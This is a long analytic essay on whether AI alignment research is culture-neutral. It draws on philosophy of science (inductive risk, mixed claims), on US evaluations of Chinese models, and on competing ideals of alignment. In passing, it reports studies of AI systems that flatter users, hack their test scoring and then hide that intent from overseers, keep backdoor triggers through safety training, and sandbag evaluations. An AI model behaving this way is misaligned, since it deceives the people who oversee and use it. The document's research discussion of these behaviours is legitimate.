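# Whether technical alignment problems are culture-neutral

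## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Much of it is technical work, such as training and testing models, examining their inner workings, and proving theorems about how learning goes wrong. Some researchers hold that this technical work is culture-neutral in the way metallurgy is, because a crack spreads through steel by the same process in Lagos and in Lima. Others reply that nobody can pose an alignment problem, choose what a system should conform to, or declare success without judging what is good or harmful, and that societies judge some of these matters differently. The dispute matters in practice because governments now test foreign models and publish judgments of them.

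### One model, two verdicts

Suppose two teams in different countries download the same language model, train it further on the same example conversations with the same settings, and end up with identical copies. One country punishes insults to its monarch by law, while newspapers in the other routinely print jokes about the royal family. Each team asks its copy the same 200 questions about kings, presidents and ministers and gets 190 frank answers, several of them rude, and ten refusals. The team from the country where newspapers print the jokes calls the model aligned, but the other team does not.

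The two teams agree about the training data, the count of answers and the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds), and each could confirm the other's figures. They disagree about how a model ought to answer a question about a king. If they settled that, they might still argue over whether a particular answer is an insult, and over how many insults in 200 answers are too many for a public release. But both teams would object to a model that mocked kings to users who seemed to dislike them and praised kings to users who seemed to admire them.

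Real evaluations come close to this. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship alongside security shortcomings as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the DeepSeek models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers as the American ones on a set of politically sensitive questions. CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported a "CCP alignment score", the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers match. A high score counts as a defect. NIST reports that Kimi K2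 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English.

By contrast, a Chinese draft standard on training data, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists content that violates socialist core values as the first safety risk in its appendix, followed by discriminatory content. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes political censorship as the bottom line of a related standard for generative AI. On a question about Tiananmen Square, one authority may require the answer that the other marks down.

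### What the words mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". It adds that these humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, which is one reason the word has several competing meanings. A system's *alignment target* is whatever the system ought to conform to. The two teams above have different targets, since one wants frank answers about monarchs and the other wants respectful ones.

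A *reward* is a number that a training procedure assigns to an output. Better outputs get higher rewards, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a programming task, the reward can be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Nobody has such a test for helpfulness. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that "helpful" resists formal specification, but that people can rate outputs for it and developers can train on the ratings. To avoid asking a person to rate every output, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict raters' scores.

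Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. *Values in science and AI alignment research*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, describes the usual steps. Raters rank several responses to the same prompt, typically by how helpful, harmless and honest they find them. Developers use the rankings to train the reward model. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score it can expect from the reward model. Raters who enjoy jokes about kings would rank the same responses differently from raters who consider such jokes criminal, so the same algorithm would produce a different chatbot from each group's rankings.

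Developers can also write the target down. A *constitution* is a list of principles used in training. In the procedure that Dung describes, the model writes a response, critiques it against the list and revises it, and developers fine-tune the model on the revisions. A model then picks which of several responses best fits the list, and those picks train the reward model in place of many human ratings. A *model specification* is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. One team's text might read "do not ridicule heads of state" and the other's "treat public figures as open to satire", without any change to the training code.

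*Robustness* means that a system keeps behaving well when its inputs are unfamiliar or hostile. A model that refuses to explain bomb-making is robust in this respect if it still refuses when the user wraps the request in a bedtime story. Bengio and colleagues define a robust system as one that behaves *safely* in a wide range of circumstances. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference with participants from 11 countries, instead defines it as one that continues to behave *as intended*. The first definition requires a view of what counts as harm, whereas the second requires only that somebody had an intention, good or bad.

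*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand what happens inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers a borderline case for this dispute. A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internal activity of two models and picking out features, which are recurring patterns in that activity. The researchers found a feature in DeepSeek-R1 and another in the Chinese model Qwen3 that they labelled "Chinese government alignment". They varied the feature's strength in steps from −4 to +4 while the model answered 30 questions on subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty and media freedom in China. Then they had Claude 4.1 Opus, from the American company Anthropic, rate how far each answer followed Chinese government positions and how far it showed censorship. How the text changes when the feature is strengthened is a matter of fact, but rating an answer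 for "censorship" requires more than facts about the text.

Claude served there as the *judge*, which is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an output counts as harmful or as a success. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and if the tasks have no answer key, the scoring rule needs a judge. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often models comply with requests to produce claims for information operations, which are organised campaigns to sway political opinion. Low compliance is not clear evidence of safety, because the headline score does not distinguish a model that refuses because a claim would do harm from one that refuses because the claim mentions China. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, complied 64 points less often when the claims were critical of China than when they were benign, and Moonshot blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts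 before they reached the model. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the China-critical claims and 70% of the benign ones.

### The two claims at full strength

The neutrality claim is most persuasive when it concerns mechanisms. Training pushes up whatever number the developers supply, even if that number fails to capture what they intended. This explanation does not depend on any particular society. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a chatbot that developers trained on user approval and that learned to pander to each user's opinions. It also describes a system that found flaws in the way its programming work was scored, produced the words "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. Users in another country would hold different opinions, so the chatbot would flatter them differently, but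 for the same reason. Dung recounts an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. They found that the standard alignment methods, used together, sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. There is no obvious reason why that result should depend on who objects to the behaviour.

A neutralist can grant that choosing a target requires a value judgment. Engineers already distinguish *validation*, which checks whether they built the right system, from *verification*, which checks whether the system meets its specification. On the neutralist view, values belong to validation, and verification is the same job everywhere. (Dung, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, draws a similar line between ethical and technical alignment.) *Scientism vs people* reports that when critics ask whose values a system will follow,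 defenders of alignment research answer that developers can configure it to the norms of a given community. Bengio and colleagues similarly hope that, in policy, each jurisdiction will act on its own values while all of them work from a common scientific foundation.

The opposing claim is that, despite this division, values enter at three points: the framing of the problem, the choice of target and the judgement of success. Someone has to frame a behaviour such as flattery as a fault worth a research programme. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises the field for focusing narrowly on technical components and reward functions, arguing that this helps the companies that build AI escape accountability. The choice of target is also contested, because people disagree about how AI should behave. *The Singapore Consensus*, though written in engineering terms, calls this disagreement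 "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but says voting and similar procedures can manage it.

The argument about the verdict is the strongest of these, because it applies to the findings themselves. A sentence such as "this training makes models harmless" looks like a measurement, but nobody can check it without a view of what harm is. Dung calls such sentences *mixed claims*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's term for empirical claims with at least one term whose definition contains a value judgment. He also argues that a disagreement about what counts as help can lead to a disagreement about what a training method does. Suppose that long and nuanced answers help people more than they realise, because they are worth an effort that users resent at the time. Someone who accepts this will think that user ratings are a poor guide to helpfulness, and so that RLHF is worse at producing helpful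 models than the published results suggest. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, makes a milder criticism of the same kind, that separating normative from technical work keeps a paper's scope manageable but obscures how the two interact.

The neutralist's best examples are mechanisms, while the critic's are words like "harmless" in the statement of results. Dung concedes that his argument may not apply to some alignment research, such as basic interpretability work on very simple systems. The argument so far has also not been about culture, since two neighbours from the same culture could disagree about what counts as a helpful answer.

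### Values, cultures and researchers

*Culture* means the shared norms, language and institutions of a society. Language can affect how a field is divided into subjects. CSET points out in a translator's note that the Chinese word *ānquán* can mean either "safety" or "security", so a Chinese standard on *ānquán* may treat the two as one subject. The rules of institutions such as standards bodies and censors are evidence of what a state demands, but only weak evidence of what its people value, so a "CCP alignment score" does not measure agreement with Chinese culture.

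A claim is *value-laden* if nobody can settle it without a judgment about what is good, harmful or important. A value judgment is *culturally variable* if societies differ on it systematically. A value-laden claim can rest on a judgment that most societies share. "A model that helps its users make nerve gas is unsafe" presupposes that mass poisoning is bad, but it would be hard to find a society that disagrees. Chinese documents partly support this. The country's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document on generative AI that, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, details 31 risks in five categories. According to ChinaTalk, the committee also told developers in that document to attend to long-term dangers, among them models that deceive humans, replicate themselves or create biological and chemical weapons.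 American safety policies list similar dangers. The later draft of a national standard dropped the passage, which suggests that regulators can share a judgment about harm and still differ over how much emphasis to give it.

People within a single society also disagree about values. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* points out that humans are not aligned with one another at any level of social organisation above the individual. Disagreement inside one country makes it hard to choose a target, but only a comparison across countries can show that culture is the cause.

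Framing may vary between cultures too, though the case for this is speculative. Daniel Bashir, drawing on an interview with the philosopher Yuk Hui, considers *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an older Chinese conception in which government draws its legitimacy from harmony with a cosmic order. Bashir suggests that if people understood technology as part of that order, "alignment with whose values?" might not arise as a separate question. He grants that people today cannot adopt this conception because they no longer believe in Heaven. The example therefore shows that someone could frame the problem differently, but not whether any laboratory does.

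A third question, which people often confuse with the other two, is whether a researcher's own background changes the result. *The religion problem in AI alignment* argues that the field has a blind spot about religious values because so many of its members are atheists. It cites a 2019 survey in which 86% of effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, reported being atheist, agnostic or non-religious. The survey covers that movement rather than alignment researchers specifically. Even if the figure is similar for alignment researchers, it is relevant to which targets and tests they think of building, but does not show that a believer who ran the same experiment would get a different result.

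*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had no correct answers to score against, so it measured how far DeepSeek-R1 departed from a set of baseline models on 100 questions about China-sensitive topics. DeepSeek-R1 departed further than the baselines in all ten categories, while a copy of it on Amazon's cloud service did not. Most of the baselines came from Western developers, and the paper warns that Eastern ones could give different results. A researcher in Shanghai who reran the audit with the same baselines should find the same gap, but one who considered Chinese models the natural baselines might find that American models deviate.

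## How values enter a science

The auditors who compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models had to choose those baselines before they could measure anything. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s over questions like whether such a choice is part of choosing a topic or part of the measurement. Nearly all of them accept a role for values in the choice of topic, but many want to keep values out of what comes after it.

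Dung uses "value" for the belief that something is desirable or ought to be the case. Some values are *epistemic*, meaning that they help people find the truth. Scientists prefer theories that predict accurately and explain a lot, and nobody objects. The *value-free ideal* concerns the other kind, such as ethical and political values. According to the ideal, these should play no part when scientists judge whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. A chemist who fudges data for money falls short of the ideal without refuting it. (From here on, "values" means the non-epistemic kind.)

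Worries about culture helped shape the value-free ideal. According to Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers wanted to keep science above the brutal cultural differences of the 1930s and 1940s. They separated how a scientist arrives at an idea from how it is justified, and held that only reason and evidence could justify it. On this view, a physicist's religion might explain why he thought of a theory, but it has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

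Dung makes a similar distinction, using terms from the philosopher Kevin Elliott. People *steer* a science when they decide which topics to study, *use* it when they base policy on its results, and *manage* it when they write codes of conduct for scientists. They *do* science when they design studies, analyse data and interpret results, which Dung calls the internal stage. He grants that the boundary is not strict, since steering research also affects how people design it. The baselines in the DeepSeek audit belong to the internal stage, because the same model might have scored differently against other baselines.

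Values plainly enter outside the internal stage. A ministry that funds research on flattery before research on bioweapons makes a value judgment, and so does an ethics board that forbids an experiment on children. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments even in their role as scientists ("qua scientist"). He thought the usual arguments for this were too weak. These were that having a science at all presupposes that knowledge is worth having, that choosing problems takes values, and that scientists are human beings with prejudices. Defenders of the value-free ideal could answer that the decisions to have a science and to study a given problem come before the science starts, and that prejudice is a fault to reduce. They could give the same answer to the complaint that too many alignment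 researchers are atheists.

### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner's own argument has four premises:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. How serious a mistake would be is an ethical question.

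Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job. Rudner compares a drug with a batch of belt buckles. People would want very strong evidence that the drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill someone. They would accept much weaker evidence that the buckles are sound. Researchers make the same kind of decision when they choose a significance level for a statistical test. At the common level of 5%, a researcher who tests a drug that does nothing will wrongly report an effect about one time in twenty. Rudner quotes an admission in a textbook that there is nothing sacred about the usual levels.

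The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name *inductive risk* to the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. A release decision shows how much can depend on it. Suppose that a developer has finished a model and that the evidence gives a probability p that the model is misaligned. Releasing a misaligned model would do harm M. Withholding an aligned one would also do harm, F, because people would go without something useful. The expected harm of releasing is pM, and the expected harm of withholding is (1 − p)F. Release is therefore the better choice only when

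pM < (1 − p)F, which is the same as p < F/(F + M).

If releasing a misaligned model is nine times as bad as withholding an aligned one (M = 9F), the threshold for withholding is a 10% probability of misalignment. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Suppose the evidence puts that probability, p, at 4%. Someone who accepts the first ratio should release the model and someone who accepts the second should withhold it, although they agree on every experiment and on the estimate. The break-even point is M = 24F, so two people who put the ratio at 30 and at 300 would both withhold the model, despite their very different views about harm.

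The calculation needs only the ratio of M to F, not the value of either one. Someone has to supply that ratio, because further testing of the model won't reveal it.

### Reporting probabilities instead

The rule for release comes from ordinary decision theory. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used a general version of it to attack Rudner's first premise. Jeffrey agreed that scientists who accept hypotheses must make value judgments. He concluded that they should not accept hypotheses, only report how probable each one is.

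His example is a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test on a sample. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is free of live virus than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the scientist accepts that hypothesis once and for all, the standard will be too lax for the doctor or too strict for the vet. If the scientist instead gives both of them the same probability, each can weigh it against what is at stake. In the release example, the evaluators would report a probability of 4% and leave M and F to the developer or the regulator.

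Rudner had already considered this reply three years earlier. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is 4% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 4%. Accepting it requires deciding that the evidence for the figure is good enough, which is again a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, including hypotheses about probabilities. He conceded that his view requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, that it would be hard to follow in practice, and that it looks nothing like science as people know it, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to his own view, but denied that they would save Rudner's.

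Jeffrey's rejoinder works better for a scientist's private beliefs than for what the scientist publishes. An evaluator can be unsure whether the right figure is 3% or 6%, but a report has to contain some figure or range, and the choice matters if the regulator's threshold is 5%. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that Rudner's argument deserved criticism, but uses this difference between private and public decisions to repair his reply about probabilities. She concludes that scientists who advise policymakers cannot, for practical reasons, avoid value judgments.

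A problem also arises before anyone has a probability to report. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, illustrates it with research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they dosed rats with dioxin for two years and looked for tumours in slides of the rats' livers. A pathologist re-examined the female rats' slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a panel of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed even though the slides were the same. The seven pathologists disagreed with one another often enough that they resorted to voting, with four votes deciding a slide.

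If a pathologist wrongly calls every borderline growth benign, dioxin will look safer than it is and the public will be exposed to it. Calling them all malignant may burden industry with needless rules. The usual precaution is to hide from the pathologist which animals received which dose. This could not fully work here, because most of the borderline growths were on slides from the two higher doses, which also showed liver damage that any pathologist would recognise.

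People who evaluate language models face similar borderline cases. Suppose they read 1,000 transcripts and find 20 clear failures and 40 doubtful ones. The failure rate is 2% if they excuse the doubtful cases and 6% if they count them as failures. A regulator who sees only "2%" cannot undo that choice. The evaluators could publish both figures, and Jeffrey would presumably approve, but a long evaluation involves many such decisions and nobody reports them all.

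Douglas distinguishes a *direct* role for values, in which they are themselves the reason for a choice, from an *indirect* role, in which they help decide how much risk of error to accept. An ethics board gives values a direct role when it forbids an experiment. Douglas allows values only an indirect role in judging what the data show, so neither a developer's hope that its model is safe nor a regulator's fear of disaster counts as evidence of how safe the model is.

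Douglas also limits the argument. The consequences of an error are not worth considering when there is virtually no chance of one, or when it would affect nobody outside the field, as in her example of research on the coherence of atom beams. Some research falls in between because it will probably be useful but the consequences of an error are hard to foresee. Douglas would settle those cases one by one.

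Jeffrey, on the opposing side, had made a similar point. A scientific law bears on so many different choices that being wrong about it has no single set of consequences. Rudner's examples, drugs and belt buckles, come from industrial quality control, where everyone knows what the product is for. Deciding whether to release a particular chatbot is also quality control, so the argument from inductive risk applies fully. The argument applies less clearly to a general finding, such as that safety training sometimes fails to remove a hidden trigger, because people may rely on the finding for many purposes. But at least one of those purposes, deciding how far to trust safety training, is easy to foresee.

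Philosophers still dispute the argument. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) concede that a recent defender of the value-free ideal has good objections to some versions of the argument, but they reply that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

### Mixed claims

Jeffrey's scientist also faces a difficulty over the meaning of words. In the release example, p was the probability that the model is *misaligned*. The two teams who disagreed about jokes at a king's expense could share all their evidence, and one could still put p at 4% and the other at 90%, because they mean different things by "misaligned".

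Words like this make an empirical claim mixed. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, counts prudential value judgments (about what is good for a person) and aesthetic ones, as well as moral and political ones. One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists use three conceptions of well-being: a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, satisfaction with life as a whole, and good functioning, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. People who move far from the office to live in a house they love might be miserable on the train every morning but more satisfied with their lives. The claim about commuting would then be true of them on one conception and false on another, without any error in the data.

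Researchers can adopt such a judgment without noticing. Alexandrova points out that a scientist who uses her field's standard data-collection procedure has implicitly endorsed the founders' view of what to measure. An alignment researcher who uses a popular harmlessness benchmark likewise implicitly endorses its creators' view of what to measure.

Mixed claims and inductive risk can each occur without the other. Rudner's hypothesis about the drug contains no evaluative term, since whether a dose is lethal is a matter of fact, but a mistake about it would be terrible. Someone who knew with certainty how every commuter felt at every moment would run no inductive risk, but would still have to decide what well-being is. Even if Jeffrey's proposal succeeded completely, it would not help with that decision.

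In *Can the science of well-being be value free?* Alexandrova argues that the legitimacy of the science of well-being depends on scientists making their value judgments openly, including the people concerned and attending to conflicts between values, rather than on finding the true theory of well-being. She does not conclude that the science is arbitrary or that it should drop its mixed claims.

### Dung's case against alignment research

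Dung's argument from inductive risk comes from Douglas's paper and her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. He assumes this argument is sound, so a reader who sides with Jeffrey will not accept the part of his case that rests on it. He adds that sciences differ in how much values influence them. He calls a field *strongly* value-laden if it contains much uncertainty, its results matter a great deal for social decisions, and mixed claims are central to it. Elliott thinks toxicology involves more value judgments than theoretical physics because its conclusions bear so directly on what governments do. Dung argues that empirical alignment research meets all three of his conditions.

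Dung's main example of a mixed claim comes from a 2022 paper on RLHF by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They reported that developers could combine their method with training in specialised skills "without any degradation in alignment or performance". They let the crowdworkers who rated the outputs decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and considered this sufficient for exploring "technical alignment". They also wrote that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help to determine which behaviour is preferable. Dung thinks they cannot set the ethical question aside so easily. It is a fact that the crowdworkers preferred certain answers, but calling those answers "aligned" assumes that crowdworkers are good judges of help and harm.

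Some evidence suggests that this habit is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values, relying heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. This is consistent with Dung's complaint but does not confirm it, since a paper can leave "value" undefined and still accurately report what raters preferred.

On inductive risk, Dung observes that the field is young and has no settled methods or theories, so its researchers will often be wrong. Their results influence which models companies release, and may come to influence which ones governments regulate. He thinks that mistaking a misaligned system for an aligned one is in many cases the worse error, though he allows that the opposite is conceivable. Some researchers already reason this way. Burns and colleagues, who tested whether a weaker model's feedback could train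 a stronger one, wrote that "given the stakes" alignment needs extremely high reliability. In the terms of the release example, they take M to be many times F. Dung's argument doesn't require people to agree on *which* harms matter. Whether they fear biased chatbots or human extinction, they think that some errors about alignment would do great harm.

This is persuasive for the studies Dung discusses, but those are not the whole field. He sets aside research that rests on formal mathematics or conceptual reasoning, so his argument does not cover theorems. His concession about basic interpretability research on very simple systems makes sense because such work has low stakes and concerns well-understood systems, so there is little inductive risk. It can often avoid mixed terms as well. "These twelve units add the two input numbers" contains no moral terms, and if it is false, the harm is probably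 limited to an embarrassing correction. Theorems and small mechanisms are among the best cases for neutrality, so Dung and a careful neutralist disagree less than their slogans suggest. They would still disagree over how much of alignment research resembles the adding circuit and how much resembles the claim by Bai and colleagues, and Dung gives no count. They would also disagree over whether researchers can keep their findings neutral by stating them conditionally ("if this is what harmless means, then…"), to which Dung replies that the field does not consistently do so.

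His manuscript carries the label "not yet peer-reviewed". As of October 2026 there appears to be no published version and no published reply.

### The substitution test

Dung's argument concerns values, and he has little to say about culture. He suggests that researchers from other countries and cultures may be inclined to make different value assumptions from those of Silicon Valley companies, but he offers no evidence that they do. A simple check helps to keep dependence on values apart from difference between cultures. Take a claim exactly as its author worded it, change one thing at a time, and see whether the claim still holds:

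1. Change the alignment target.
2. Change the judge.
3. Change the cost of errors.
4. Change the society consulted about the target, the judge and the costs.

This report calls this the *substitution test*. It is not an established method, but it closely resembles one of Alexandrova's rules for mixed claims, which is to check whether their value presuppositions are invariant to disagreements. A claim that fails under any of the first three changes depends on values. Only the fourth change can show that a claim varies between cultures.

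The model that was asked 200 questions about kings, presidents and ministers can serve as a test case. "It declined to answer ten of them" stays true under every change, because a refusal remains a refusal whatever anyone wanted. "It is aligned" stops being true when the target changes from frankness to respect. "It insulted nobody" may stay true when the target changes but stop being true when the judge changes, if the new judge finds an insult where the old one found a joke. "It is safe enough to release" can stop being true under the third change alone, as it did when the estimate stayed at 4% and only the ratio of M to F changed.

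A different verdict from a replacement judge is evidence about values only if both judges understand the same outputs equally well. If the replacement reads Chinese badly or loses count, the disagreement shows incompetence instead. The result also depends on which substitutes people think of. A single failure is enough to show that a claim depends on values, but a claim that has survived three alternative targets might fail with a fourth that nobody proposed.

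Changing the society takes more work than the other changes because it requires evidence about what people in different places would choose. Interviewing one person from each country is not enough, since two people from the same country might disagree as much as two people from different countries. Many claims that fail under an earlier change will hold under this one. For example, "This model is unsafe because it teaches users to make nerve gas" fails if the target is to obey every user without exception, but no known society would choose that target for a public chatbot.

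Even a real difference between countries may have nothing to do with culture. Suppose two health ministries are deciding whether to release the same medical chatbot. Both put the probability that it is misaligned at 4%, and both count every death equally. In one country patients can see a doctor the same day. In the other the nearest doctor is two days' travel away, so withholding a sound chatbot would lead to more deaths. This makes F larger and the threshold higher in the second country, so its ministry may be right to release the chatbot, because doctors are scarce, while the other is right to withhold it.

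## What is being aligned, and to what

The first step of the substitution test, changing the alignment target, is hard to apply to a claim that names no target, such as "this method makes models aligned". Choosing a target is part of framing the problem, the earliest point at which values could enter alignment research. Framing looks like directing research rather than doing it, but it may also affect what researchers measure and when they declare success, and those choices belong to the internal stage.

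### Three meanings of alignment

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, observe that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should be able to say what has to conform to what. They describe three ideals that answer this question differently.

Under *task reliability*, a system's measurable behaviour has to conform to its developers' intentions. It is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible, so a model that describes a photograph wrongly is misaligned. *Social judiciousness* applies to deployed systems in the settings where people use them, and its standard comes from outside the company. A system fails if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. *Takeover avoidance* is mainly about future systems more capable than people. The outcome that such a system works towards, which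 may differ from the one its developers specified, must not involve taking control from humans.

Suppose a video site builds a recommender to increase clicks, and it succeeds by showing people angrier and angrier political videos. The engineers call it aligned because it does what they built it to do, critics call it misaligned because it divides the public, and both can be right. Someone concerned with AI takeover might take little interest in the recommender because it cannot seize control.

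The ideals also differ in how far they depend on values. Whether the recommender does what its developers intended is a factual question, even if the intention was bad. The definition of social judiciousness includes the word "undesirable", so every verdict under it is a mixed claim. Some of these verdicts probably vary between cultures, since a decline in religious observance would alarm people in one country and please people in another. Takeover avoidance also requires a judgment about what is undesirable, but almost everyone shares that judgment because losing control would defeat most other aims.

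### Where the ideals conflict

Jha and colleagues argue that researchers sometimes cannot pursue all three ideals at once. Their main example is *hallucination*, in which a language model presents false statements as fact. Researchers who worry about misinformation want to reduce hallucination, which they see as a harm from incompetence because the model does damage by being bad at something. A takeover would be a harm from misdirected competence. A model with more accurate knowledge may also understand its own situation better, including when people are testing it. It could use that understanding to scheme against its overseers or to *sandbag*, deliberately doing badly on a test. Someone who fears takeover might therefore object to work on hallucination unless it comes with specific countermeasures.

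The weak step is inferring a better understanding of the situation from fewer false statements. A developer could reduce hallucination by training the model to answer "I don't know" more often, which would give it no new facts. Another of the paper's examples suggests that hallucination and competence can increase together. Training a model to do better on mathematics can leave it hallucinating more, and Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which had higher hallucination rates than GPT-4.5. They report no measurements of the trade-off and list it among the questions for future research.

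A better example is *chain of thought*, the text that a model produces while it works through a problem. Developers can train a model to keep this text free of anything that looks objectionable, but the model may learn to hide its intent, as the system that wrote "let's hack" learned to disguise its plans. Judged by task reliability, this training is progress, at least on the outputs developers can see, but it may destroy a warning sign that is useful for avoiding a takeover.

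### Whether the dispute is about facts or values

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that people who disagree about alignment merely want different things. They reply that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must find takeover implausible. They say its plausibility is a factual question, though a speculative one. They cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called the scale of the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown", and the linguist Emily Bender, who called such concerns "nonsense".

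This matters for the neutrality question, because it means that two people with the same values could still frame the problem differently. But "must" is too strong. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of a takeover this century at 2%. One of them works on preventing it. The other works on hospital software that gives Black patients worse care, because she thinks that people who are already suffering have the first claim on her help. They agree on the probability and disagree about priorities. (If she had instead doubted that anyone could yet do useful work on takeover, the disagreement would have been factual again.)

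Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use the term *distraction argument* for a similar view, that concern about unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Someone can accept this argument and still think catastrophe is possible. On the other side, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that once everyone is extinct other issues "cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva, 2026, *Whose Safety?*). Tegmark is partly ranking harms, and a better estimate of the probability of extinction would not settle whether his ranking is right.

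Another version of the objection holds that a single concept of alignment covers all three ideals. Jha and colleagues answer that if an intervention advances one ideal and sets back another, no single ideal can unite them, just as nothing can be red all over and green all over. But this argument would also rule out health as a single ideal. Chemotherapy shrinks tumours and can damage the heart, and doctors regard both effects as bearing on health. Someone could similarly aim for "AI that does no serious harm" and count misinformation and takeover as two of the harms. They would then have to decide how much of one harm to accept to reduce the other, much as the developer in the release example needed the ratio of M to F.

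A more modest objection is that the ideals mostly converge in practice. Jha and colleagues find this more plausible and grant that filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models can serve several ideals. They worry that an official who cares about demographic bias might end up with an audit of whether the model can copy itself. But that would be a mistake in ordering the audit, and a regulator with enough money could order both audits. Jha and colleagues also say they have found no published positive argument for broad convergence. That is fair, but a few plausible conflicts don't show that conflict is common either.

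AI safety and AI ethics researchers form separate groups. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then looked at who had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The gap is noticeable but not enormous, and about half of the authors in the network had papers that matched keywords from both lists.

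Jha and colleagues describe Roytburg and Miller's study as one of citations, though it measures co-authorship. They are right that it cannot show whether the two groups' aims conflict. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers between the groups are more social and institutional than intellectual, and they propose shared benchmarks. Jha and colleagues consider such proposals premature until someone has worked out where the aims diverge.

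### Aligned for whom

Two people can agree on an ideal and still disagree about whose intentions or interests it should serve. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, builds his account around this. He borrows a framework from economics in which a *principal*, such as an employer, delegates a task to an *agent*, such as an employee, who may not act as the principal would like. With an AI system as the agent, he argues, misalignment can arise along three axes:

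- **Objectives:** the goal written into the system differs from the one its principals really have.
- **Information:** the principals cannot observe, understand or verify what the system does.
- **Principals:** the people who build, use or are affected by the system want different things.

His running example is software that predicts crime. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but data on future crimes doesn't exist, so developers train the model on records of past arrests, which reflect where police have been more than where crime happens. The model sends more officers to neighbourhoods that were already heavily policed, they make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. This is a failure of objectives. Residents cannot inspect the model, which is a failure of information. They are the most affected by it but have the least say in correcting it, which is a failure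 on the principals axis. Progress on one axis can make another worse. Consulting more residents, for example, might make it harder for the city to write down a single objective.

LaCroix allows that some systems are much easier to align. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, has an objective that people can state formally, and few people have a direct stake in it. His "scaling hypothesis" is that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied groups. He presents this as a claim about structure rather than a theorem and does not test it with data. If he is right, cultural differences should complicate alignment far more for a chatbot used in 100 countries than for AlphaFold.

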